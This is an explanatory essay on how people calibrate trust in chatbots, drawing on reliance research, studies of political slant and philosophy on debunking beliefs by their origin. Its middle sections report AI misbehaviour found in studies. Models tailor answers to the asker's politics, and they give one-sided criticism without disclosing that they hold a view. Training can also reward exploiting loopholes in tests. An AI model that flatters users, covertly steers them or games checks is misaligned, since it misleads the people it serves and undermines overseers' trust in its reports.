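# How people calibrate trust in conversational AI, and whether assuming that it is biased helps

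## What does it mean to trust a chatbot the right amount?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how often that system is right. Engineers and psychologists first studied it in people who work with automatic equipment, such as pilots and paper mill operators. It now matters to anyone who uses a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each of these runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and other material (its training data) and then composes its own answers. Wrong answers are often as fluent and confident as right ones, and users have to decide which to accept.

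Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether coal or nuclear power has caused more deaths per unit of electricity, and it answers, without hedging, that coal has, by a wide margin. The user thinks, "It only says that because of its training data." That may be true, but the user still has to accept the answer, reject it and go with a hunch, or find a way to check it.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people and automatic systems, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. For a chatbot, trust is a user's expectation that its answers are dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it. Trust and reliance often don't match. A student with ten minutes left may hand in an answer she doubts, and someone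 who trusts a chatbot completely may still do a sum in his head because that is quicker. So asking people how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out what they do with it.

People can rely on a system too much or neglect one that would have helped. The usual names for these errors are "misuse" and "disuse", which Parasuraman and Riley used in a 1997 paper on automation. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers forget how rare the danger is when they set the alarm's threshold. They also described "abuse", in which designers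 and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must work with the result.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the concepts of misuse and disuse to language models, calling them over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance here means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Over-trust and under-trust are the attitudes that lead to these mistakes. A single mistake does not show that the user's level of trust was unreasonable, since someone with well-founded confidence in a system that is right 95% of the time will still sometimes accept a wrong answer. Over-reliance is also easier to notice than under-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six invented citations from a language model, but we would be unlikely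 to hear about a lawyer who deleted six real ones.

### Bias and random error

The user in the example suspects more than an occasional mistake. Bias is error that leans in one direction, whereas random error can go either way. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased, but one that reads a little high some days and a little low on others is only imprecise. Likewise, a chatbot might estimate the cost of government programmes too high about as often as too low. If its estimates were too low whenever one particular party had proposed the programme, it would have a political slant, which is one kind of bias. A chatbot that always underestimates how long a recipe takes is also biased.

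Averaging several estimates reduces random error but not a bias they share. Someone who knows the direction and size of a bias can correct for it, and a later section explains the arithmetic. Most users know neither, so they rely on perceived bias, the bias they think a system has, which may not match the real one. A natural response is a blanket discount, which means lowering trust in all of a system's answers by the same amount.

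### Calibration and discrimination

If a chatbot gets 80% of a user's questions right and she expects it to get 80% right, her trust is calibrated. She may still have no idea which answers are right. Telling a system's right answers from its wrong ones is a separate ability, called discrimination.

Lee and See had words for some of what lies between the two. "Resolution" is how far a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. "Specificity" is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. A user with specific trust might rely on a chatbot to explain a point of grammar and doubt it about yesterday's council meeting. (Whether people come to adjust their trust in this way is a question for experiments, which a later section describes.)

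Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, makes the difference exact. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, followed them in using it to model how people take advice from AI. In this model, every answer leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers leave a better impression on average, but some look odd, and some wrong answers look excellent. The user sets a threshold and accepts any answer that seems sounder than that. Raising the threshold keeps out more answers of both kinds, and lowering it lets more of both in. To reject more wrong answers without losing right ones, the user needs impressions that better distinguish the two, which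 moving the threshold can't provide.

In the notation of Berger and colleagues, the hit rate H is the share of right answers that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The position of the threshold is

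c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is negative for people inclined to accept and positive for people inclined to reject. Researchers call c "response bias". The name is unlucky here, because c describes the user's readiness to accept advice and has nothing to do with any slant in the model.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 open questions and gets 80 right. A user who rejects an answer works the question out alone and gets it right half the time, whether or not the model did. User A accepts 90% of answers regardless of quality. User B, who has been made generally suspicious, accepts 60%, also regardless of quality. User C has some skill at telling right answers from wrong ones and decides which to accept on that basis.

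| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Answers rejected | Right after working alone | Final total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts 90% regardless | 72 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 77 |
| B: accepts 60% regardless | 48 | 12 | 40 | 20 | 68 |
| C: accepts selectively | 76 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 84 |

User B accepted 12 wrong answers, a third fewer than user A's 18. But B ended up with nine fewer correct answers than A, because B also rejected 32 right answers out of suspicion and recovered only half of them through their own work. Accepting fewer errors therefore does not prove better judgement. In signal detection terms, A and B both have a d′ of zero, meaning that neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. B's suspicion only raised the threshold for accepting an answer (c), from A's −1.28 to −0.25. User C has a d′ of about 1.9 and a threshold between theirs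 (c of −0.70).

A user who cannot tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones would get 50 right by working alone, plus three more for every ten chatbot answers accepted. Accepting all 100 gives 80, which is more than A or B gets. User C scores higher still, despite accepting fewer answers than A, because 12 of the 16 answers C rejected were wrong. A user who accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would get 90.

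B ends up with 32 wrong final answers and A with 23, so B's caution does not help if every wrong answer does equal harm. It can help if a mistake that comes from the chatbot does more damage than one of the user's own, perhaps because rejecting an answer means taking no action for the moment. With these numbers, the extra damage from each such mistake must exceed the value of one and a half right answers before B does better than A. Beyond that point, a user who cannot tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones would do better still to stop asking it such questions.

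*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, gives the formula from signal detection theory for how strong the evidence against an answer should be before a user rejects it. The required strength is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, multiplied by the loss from rejecting a right answer and divided by the loss from accepting a wrong one. In the example, the ratio is four to one and the two losses are equal, at half a right answer each. A warning sign therefore justifies rejection only if it is more than four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. A reference that can't be found might well meet that standard. The thought "It only says that because of its training data" does not meet it in that general form, because it applies equally to every answer. To help a user tell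 right answers from wrong ones, it would have to be limited to the questions on which the training data mislead.

User A's record also shows how the word "over-reliance" can mislead. A accepted 18 wrong answers and rejected only 8 right ones, which suggests that A relies on the model too much. But because A cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, A would have scored higher by accepting more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but the main source of loss seemed to be accepting bad advice.

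Guo and colleagues split the loss from relying on an AI badly into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. To separate the two, they compare each participant with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best occasions. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem.

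On other tasks, people tend to rely on AI too little. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. These were classification tasks with a definite answer, not open conversations, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's first judgement, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted them, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Out of every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. People ended up right in roughly 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements, but would have been right in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer.

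That does not mean people should generally trust AI more, because the remedy depended on the task. When people had to spot fakes in one set of hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, close to chance. Taking more of the AI's advice would have helped them a great deal. In judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. Their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, but they had trouble telling good advice from bad.

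Research on misinformation shows that an intervention can seem to work without improving people's judgement. Bad News is an online game meant to protect players against false news. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes how Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed all the available data on it with methods from signal detection theory. In all but two cases, players had become more willing to call headlines false but no better at telling true ones from false ones, which made them like user B. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a larger analysis of how people judge headlines, measures the two effects separately. Its 194,438 participants showed a large ability to tell true headlines from false ones (1.12 standard deviations) and a smaller tendency towards scepticism (0.32). Judging headlines differs from judging chatbot answers, but anyone who tests a warning about AI could also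 mistake greater scepticism for better judgement.

### How studies measure reliance

Experimenters usually have participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then revise their answer if they wish. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this design in 20. The first answer helps show whether participants relied on the AI, because those who end up agreeing with it may have held the same answer all along.

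The simplest measure that uses people's answers both before and after they see the advice is the switch fraction, which is how often they change their answer. It doesn't distinguish people who abandon right answers from people who abandon wrong ones. All the studies in the review therefore also used some measure that depends on whether the advice was right, and just under half used the same pair of rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who began with a wrong answer accept right advice, and *relative self-reliance* is how often people who began with a right answer keep it when the advice is wrong.

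These rates come close to measuring discrimination, but they leave out every case in which the user's first answer matches the advice, because reliance cannot be inferred from those cases, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. On open questions, a user and a chatbot can also both be wrong in different ways, and neither rate covers the user who swaps one wrong answer for another. The design is also somewhat artificial, since few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot, and having to do so may make them more attached to it.

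For numerical estimates researchers can use the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 200, hears 300 and settles on 250 has given the advice a weight of one half. This measure captures partial reliance, which recording only whether people switch answers cannot. It doesn't show whether the advice deserved that weight, and it is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. A more basic limit, Ibrahim and colleagues point out, is that a conversation seldom yields a number or a single point of decision. A user may adopt a chatbot's arguments but reject its recommendation, and it is then unclear whether that user relied on it.

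When people write free text, researchers can estimate their reliance on AI by comparing wording. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans and could ask an AI for advice, and researchers scored how similar each final plan was to the AI's proposal. Among people who asked for advice, 53% of final plans were more than 80% similar to the proposal, compared with 5% among those who declined it. This is strong evidence that the advice influenced the plans, but similarity scores can't distinguish people who read the proposal and judged it good from those who pasted it in unread. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) calls these "active rational reliance" and "passive blind compliance".

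Another approach is to plant errors in an AI's draft and count how many a person catches. If only catches count, the best strategy is to object to everything, and user B would look better than user A. Peh and colleagues therefore place true but surprising statements beside the errors and require candidates to leave those alone. When the designers instructed the model to state a falsehood, it refused and sometimes explained why, which gave the planted error away, so they now have software insert the errors afterwards. Even with this balance, people who know they are checking a draft are more on guard than in ordinary use, where nobody tells them there is something to find.

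Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify what users did next in real conversations after a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation. After 28.7% of 368,644 such replies, the user asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it. The rest carried on without a visible check. The researchers label this "accepting", though some of those users may have looked the matter up elsewhere or privately dismissed the answer. The transcripts also do not establish which answers were right or whether users' objections were correct, so we cannot tell whether 28.7% is too much scrutiny or too little.

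## Do a model's answers only repeat its training data?

"It only says that because of its training data" is a claim about causes, and for the answer about coal and nuclear power it is partly true. A model that had learned from no text about energy could not compare the two. But text is only the first of several things that shape an answer, and some of the others can push it in another direction. (Whether an answer's origin is a reason to discount it is a separate question, for the next section.)

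### From text to answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous collection of text. Each prediction leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Bias can come from who wrote the text and from what the developer chose to collect. For instance, a reactor accident probably attracts far more writing per death than soot from a coal power station does. A model that echoed the general tone of that writing might well rate nuclear power as more dangerous than coal, and it would be accurate to say that the mistake came from the training data. The correct answer, that coal has killed more people, presumably comes more from the smaller body of writing that counts the deaths.

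Pretraining alone does not produce a chatbot. Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a model with only pretraining, when asked for the capital of France, is likely to continue with another question, perhaps about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this in post-training, starting with examples that pair a prompt with a good response. About a thousand pairs can be enough, which suggests that they mainly teach the model how to respond and add few facts. The people who write the examples still influence the model's tone and how readily it hedges.

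The next stage of training uses human ratings. In the procedure Timoneda describes, the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The rankings reflect the raters' tastes as well as their judgement. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so the training rewards agreement and produces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the person asking. Past a certain point, more of this training makes answers worse by the standard the ratings were meant to capture.

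Sycophancy is a bias towards the views of whoever is asking, so it has no fixed political direction. The rankings are data in a broad sense, but a user who blames the training data is unlikely to mean them.

Developers also write down what a good answer is, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. In these documents, they have to decide which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. If they treat the coal question as factual, the user gets a plain answer. If they treat it as a political controversy, a model trained on the same text may give her a paragraph for each side.

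Developers can train a model without raters on mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. The model makes many attempts, a program checks each one, and training strengthens whatever led to the successes. The model learns from its own attempts and the results of these checks, which "training data" describes poorly. Bias can still enter, because a test with a loophole rewards answers that exploit it. A scoring rule that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards confident guessing, which may be one reason wrong answers sound as sure as right ones.

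Developers can also influence a chatbot's answers after training. They usually place instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of the conversation, and may add filters that block a request or alter a reply. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's answers on a political topic overnight, with no change to the model. Timoneda points out that developers disclose only part of all this, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

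Many chatbots also search the web or the user's files and add what they find to the model's input. An answer about last month's energy prices then comes from those documents, and any slant may come from the search engine's ranking or from whoever wrote the top results. This source of slant is the easiest for users to check, because they can open the pages.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. For the coal question, a model might estimate the deaths from each source and the electricity each produces, then divide the deaths by the electricity. It can reach a result this way that no document in its training data contains. But an early choice, such as counting deaths from accidents and leaving out those from air pollution, affects the final answer, and that choice could itself reflect the training data.

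The last cause is the user. A leading question such as "Isn't nuclear power far deadlier than coal?" can get a different reply than a neutral one, and less obvious cues can matter too. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and people of known age, sex and ethnicity, and added to the end of each a question whose answer should not depend on the asker, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor. In some subject areas, the two models they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, responded differently to different groups on more than half of the questions. On politically charged factual questions, answers were more conservative for older people and more liberal for younger ones.

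Kearney and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" across thousands of conversations, so even a small shift counts as a significant difference, and the result does not mean that half the answers flipped. For medicine and law, they also picked the questions on which each model was least certain. Still, no general statement about training data would lead anyone to expect an answer to depend on the asker's age.

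### A lean that changes with the asker

Researchers usually measure a model's political slant by giving it a fixed questionnaire and scoring its answers. These audits mostly place the leading models left of centre. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) reproduced that result with six models and three questionnaires. They then kept the questions the same and changed the person asking them, collecting 30,990 responses in all.

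When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 survey questions that most divided the two groups. The share fell to 14–43%, depending on the model, when the asker first claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The answers moved about eight times as far to the right for the conservative asker as they moved to the left for the progressive one.

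Törnberg and Schimmel suspect the models already treat an anonymous asker as someone on the left. They had the models pick the answer the asker would want to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. When the asker gave no identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for a declared progressive. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When the asker claimed to be an academic studying AI, the answers hardly changed.

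This is good evidence that the usual audits partly measure sycophancy, but weaker evidence of how much. A model that starts close to the Democratic end has little room to move further left, which must account for some of the lopsidedness. The researchers also caution that a model's description of what an asker wants may have little to do with how it produces its answers. The leftward lean under the standard prompt is real in any case, and few people state their party at the start of a conversation.

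People do choose how they word a question, however, and the wording can change a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each question had two versions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and in 4.2% of pairs for three closed ones. Across all ten models, answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Building a partisan assumption into the question moved answers further, by 1.14 points.

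Still, the answers stayed on the same side in about five out of six pairs for the open-weight models and in nearly all pairs for the closed ones, so the models' positions are fairly stable. The paired terms are also not perfect synonyms, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, and a careful person might answer the two versions slightly differently. They suggest two possible causes, which are the political contexts in which the words appear in the training data and, where a model adapts to a user's stated views, training on human ratings. Their experiment does not separate the two.

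Timoneda's own experiment is closer to ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations with six chatbots, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, then asked for the chatbot's view on a topic. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on either side, and Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude gave a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Five of the six gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism.

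No single number describes a chatbot's slant, so a user who corrects for one can increase the error. Suppose a conservative has told a chatbot his politics, and he mentally shifts each answer to the right because he has heard that chatbots lean left. On some topics, some models have already shifted their answers to the right to suit him, so his correction adds to the error. On settled factual questions, who is asking seems to matter less, though the results of Kearney and colleagues suggest that it can still matter.

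### What a model could be said to believe

If a model's answer changes with the asker, it is hard to say what the model "believes". Believing a position could mean giving the same answer however people word the question. It could mean representing the position internally as correct, whether or not the output shows it. Or it could mean tending to act on the position, so that it affects what the model recommends or does when nobody has asked for its opinion.

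These can differ, as experiments in *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) show. The researchers gave six models 220 questions that have no agreed answer, on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model choose a side six times per question and called the result its position. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who faced the decision in real life.

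Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the sign so that plus meant the side the model had chosen. Each question therefore has two scores, s₁ for when the user favours the model's side and s₂ for when the user opposes it. From these they calculated

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2 and ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ 2.

A model that fully backs whichever side the user favours scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the ask influence is 4. A model that argues for its own side regardless of the user scores +4 both times, so its own influence is 4 and the ask influence is 0.

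All six models argued an assigned side almost perfectly, with an average ask influence of 3.87, so they would all have passed an ordinary test of even-handedness. They differed when a user wanted help thinking a question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user's lean, Grok 4.6 pushed its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Of these last two, only Muse had many strong positions to withhold. In the forced choice, it took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, while Sonnet did so on only 4%.

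The models' positions also affected their criticism. In these discussions, 46% of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's position, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of all the critical replies, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view. Sonnet disclosed one in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%. All six models pushed their positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy.

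One-sided criticism can still be sound, and on questions with no agreed answer nobody can score these replies for accuracy. Other language models also did the scoring, and each kind of request had only one English template. But these limitations don't easily explain the gap between 46% and 16%, because the questions were the same and only the user's lean changed. A user who mistakes such a reply for a neutral survey of the arguments will give it more weight than she would give an opinion. The six models probably learned from much of the same text, so differences this large more likely come from post-training, as Pradhan and colleagues also conclude.

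The researchers looked for an internal representation of a model's position using a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numerical activity inside the model while it processes a prompt. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user almost perfectly, yet a probe identified the side it had picked in the forced choice with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. The researchers then altered the activity to push against the model's own side. Qwen's average score in discussions with users went from +1.29 to −1.76, while a random push of the same strength did not reverse it. Ministral's score also reversed, but Muse's barely changed. The probe may be detecting something broader than a position, such as the model's general manner as an assistant. These tests were possible only on the three open-weight models.

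Ministral's answers therefore showed no fixed view on these policies, although its internal activity did. Pradhan and colleagues avoid the word "belief" for what they measured, but someone deciding whether to accept an answer can say that a model believes a claim if it keeps giving that answer when the wording and the asker change. This definition implies nothing about conviction or inner experience. In this sense, a chatbot may well believe that coal has killed more people than nuclear power, but have no belief about some questions of immigration policy.

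### Answers that were not in the data

A stable answer could still repeat something in the training data. The clearest counterexamples are answers that nobody had written down. One concerns the elliptic curves behind a widely used American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message or published a program. Each curve depends on a starting number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for the standard adopted in 2000 and never explained them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it could exploit.

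The best available explanation for the NIST elliptic curve seeds was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People searched for the phrase but didn't find it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, without mentioning the phrase, and had an answer in under half an hour.

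*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the search. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random number generator of the kind that shipped with programming tools in the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for its traces. In some seeds, every block of 32 binary digits began with a zero. The odds of that happening by chance were 1 in 5,810, but one common generator, lrand48, always produces it. Such a generator can be run backwards, so Claude worked back from the seeds to the numbers that had started it. For the main group of ten curves, these were all clock readings between May 1997 and April 1998.

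People can check this result without trusting the model. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he verified it by writing his own version of the procedure, three years after he had announced a reward for the answer. If the generator starts from the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the most familiar curve, P-256. Valsorda estimates that choosing the starting time freely would have given the NSA about a billion options. The best-known proposal for how it could have planted a weakness needed roughly a trillion times as many. It is still not known why about half of the usable seeds went unpublished.

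The story of the joke phrase had been on the public web for years, so the training data very probably included it. A model that only repeated its data would have repeated the story. Claude's knowledge of old random number generators surely came from text as well, but it reached its conclusion by combining that knowledge with the seeds and testing the result. This one success, on a problem with an unusually decisive check, is weak evidence of how often models get such things right.

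In mathematics, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, in November 2026. The conjecture implies that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, cannot be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers such checking a much higher standard than mathematical journals normally demand.

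### How a learner can be more accurate than its sources

Even without any discovery, a model can do better than the typical text it learned from, because separate errors tend to cancel. Suppose that n sources estimate some quantity. Each estimate is the truth plus an error b that all the sources share, plus an error of its own with a typical size of σ. If the sources' own errors are independent and centre on zero, the average of the estimates has an expected squared error of

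b² + σ² ÷ n.

If the sources' errors are independent, with a standard deviation (σ) of 20, a single source is typically off by 20 and the average of 100 sources by only 2. If all the sources also share an error of 15, a single source is typically off by 25 and the average of 100 by just over 15. Adding a million more sources would not bring the average's typical error below 15.

The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. If 101 writers answer independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a popular misconception cuts each writer's chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

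A model that learns to predict text and then gives the most probable answer does something like counting these votes. Mistakes that only one writer makes are rare, so the model gives the answer that many writers share instead. The count is far from ideal, since the model may count copies of one article as separate opinions, though it can also learn that some kinds of source are more reliable than others. Similarly, asking several chatbots adds less than it seems to, because they have learned from overlapping text and may share its errors.

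The joke phrase was a shared error. Every retelling went back to the same hazy recollection, so averaging the retellings would only have made the story look better supported. The seeds themselves exposed the error because they were evidence that did not depend on anyone's memory.

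## Is a belief's origin in training data a reason to discount it?

A user who thinks "It only says that because of its training data" usually wants to do more than explain an answer. She means it as a reason to give the answer less weight. In full, with P standing for whatever the model said, her reasoning might be:

1. The model says P because of its training.
2. That training would have made it say P whether or not P was true.
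3. So the fact that the model says P is no evidence that P is true.

This is a debunking argument, which means an argument that a belief (or here an answer) deserves less confidence because of what caused it.

The first premise is usually true, at least if "training" includes post-training. By itself it proves nothing, since training also explains why the model says that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for treating a claim's origin as if it settled whether the claim is true. Sometimes the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Likewise, if a model says that coal has killed more people than nuclear power because it learned from studies that counted the deaths, an account of its training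 is also an account of the evidence.

The argument depends on its second premise. That premise holds for a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, whose reading gives no information about the temperature even when it happens to be right. But the premise needs careful wording, because 17 × 24 can only be 408, and it makes little sense to ask what a model would say if it were something else. It is more useful to ask whether the model gives answers of this kind about as often when they are wrong as when they are right. That varies by topic, so nobody can establish the premise for everything a chatbot says. It is also a matter of degree, and the next section covers how much to discount a partly informative answer.

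Even where the argument works, it doesn't show that P is false. A user who disregards the answer about coal is left with whatever she had before she asked, which may be only a vague impression that nuclear power is deadlier.

### Beliefs that come from an upbringing

Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of argument as a challenge to people's own beliefs. In 1961 G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, and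 this disturbed him.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) starts from Cohen's case and defines an irrelevant influence as something that has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has some such influence. If that were enough to discredit a belief, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything, yet some of these influences do seem to be good grounds for doubt.

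One response, from Ronald Dworkin, is that someone with good reasons for a belief still has them after learning where it came from, and can count it as luck that their upbringing pointed them the right way. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it, even though the hypnotism has no bearing on which city is the capital.

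White argues that the worry is really about disagreement. He thinks Cohen should be troubled because capable people at Harvard would look at the same arguments and conclude the opposite. Vavova replies that people brainwashed by a dictator have reason to worry when they find out, even if everyone in the country agrees. Disagreement can also point to a different kind of error. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably just made a slip, whereas the split between Oxford and Harvard suggests a systematic error.

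To separate harmless influences from harmful ones, Vavova imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill old people. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden images, which made them misread the data in favour of one conclusion, but won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably argue that you must have been in the unaffected half because pet therapy works, since that argument assumes the belief in question. The experimenters might also have been misled by hidden images at some point, but they have no evidence that they were, whereas you have evidence of a 50% chance that you were.

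She concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter principle that people should lose confidence whenever they lack independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, because they would have no other beliefs left to check them against.

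Under Vavova's principle, Cohen should probably lose some confidence, because he thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, their graduates disagreed systematically, and at least one group had to be wrong. He might have been entitled to keep his view had he known, say, that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was so charismatic that students adopted his opinions wholesale, while his counterpart at Oxford was dull.

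Knowing that a model learned a belief from text gives no independent reason to expect a mistake, just as knowing that a person was brought up to believe something doesn't. Knowing that the text gives reactor accidents far more attention than air pollution does give such a reason, because it identifies a way the model's answer could be wrong and the likely direction of the error. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it has affected them.

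If learning something from other people's words is enough to discredit it, the user must also discount her own beliefs learned the same way, including her belief that chatbots are biased. She probably picked that up from articles, friends and social media, where a chatbot's blunder makes a better story than a correct answer. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines the common habit of rejecting what others say by attributing biases to them, and asks how often this can keep a belief rational in the face of disagreement. A user who discounts what the chatbot says but not her own beliefs needs some reason to think her sources are better on the question at hand. She may have one. For example, the audits described in the previous section are evidence of political slant, but only in particular models and on particular topics.

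The parallel with upbringing has a limit, which favours the sceptical user. A person cannot set aside everything she believes to check whether she is reliable, but she can set aside a chatbot and test it against a calculator, a reference book or a public record. So she can reasonably demand evidence that a chatbot is reliable before she relies on it, without having to doubt everything. But pointing out that a chatbot's beliefs come from training data doesn't show that it is unreliable.

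### How a model differs from a well-read person

Someone might accept all this about people and still think a model's origins are worse. One reason is that people with different upbringings make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas a developer's decision about how to treat a topic can affect every user of its chatbot at once.

This doesn't make any particular answer less likely to be true, just as an encyclopaedia is no less accurate because a million people own it. But it does make errors harder to notice, because users who compare notes will often agree, much as in Vavova's dictatorship. It also gives companies, governments and others a motive to interfere. These are good reasons for suspicion on topics where someone with influence over the model has a stake in the answer, but they give little reason to doubt what it says about topics like the boiling point of ethanol.

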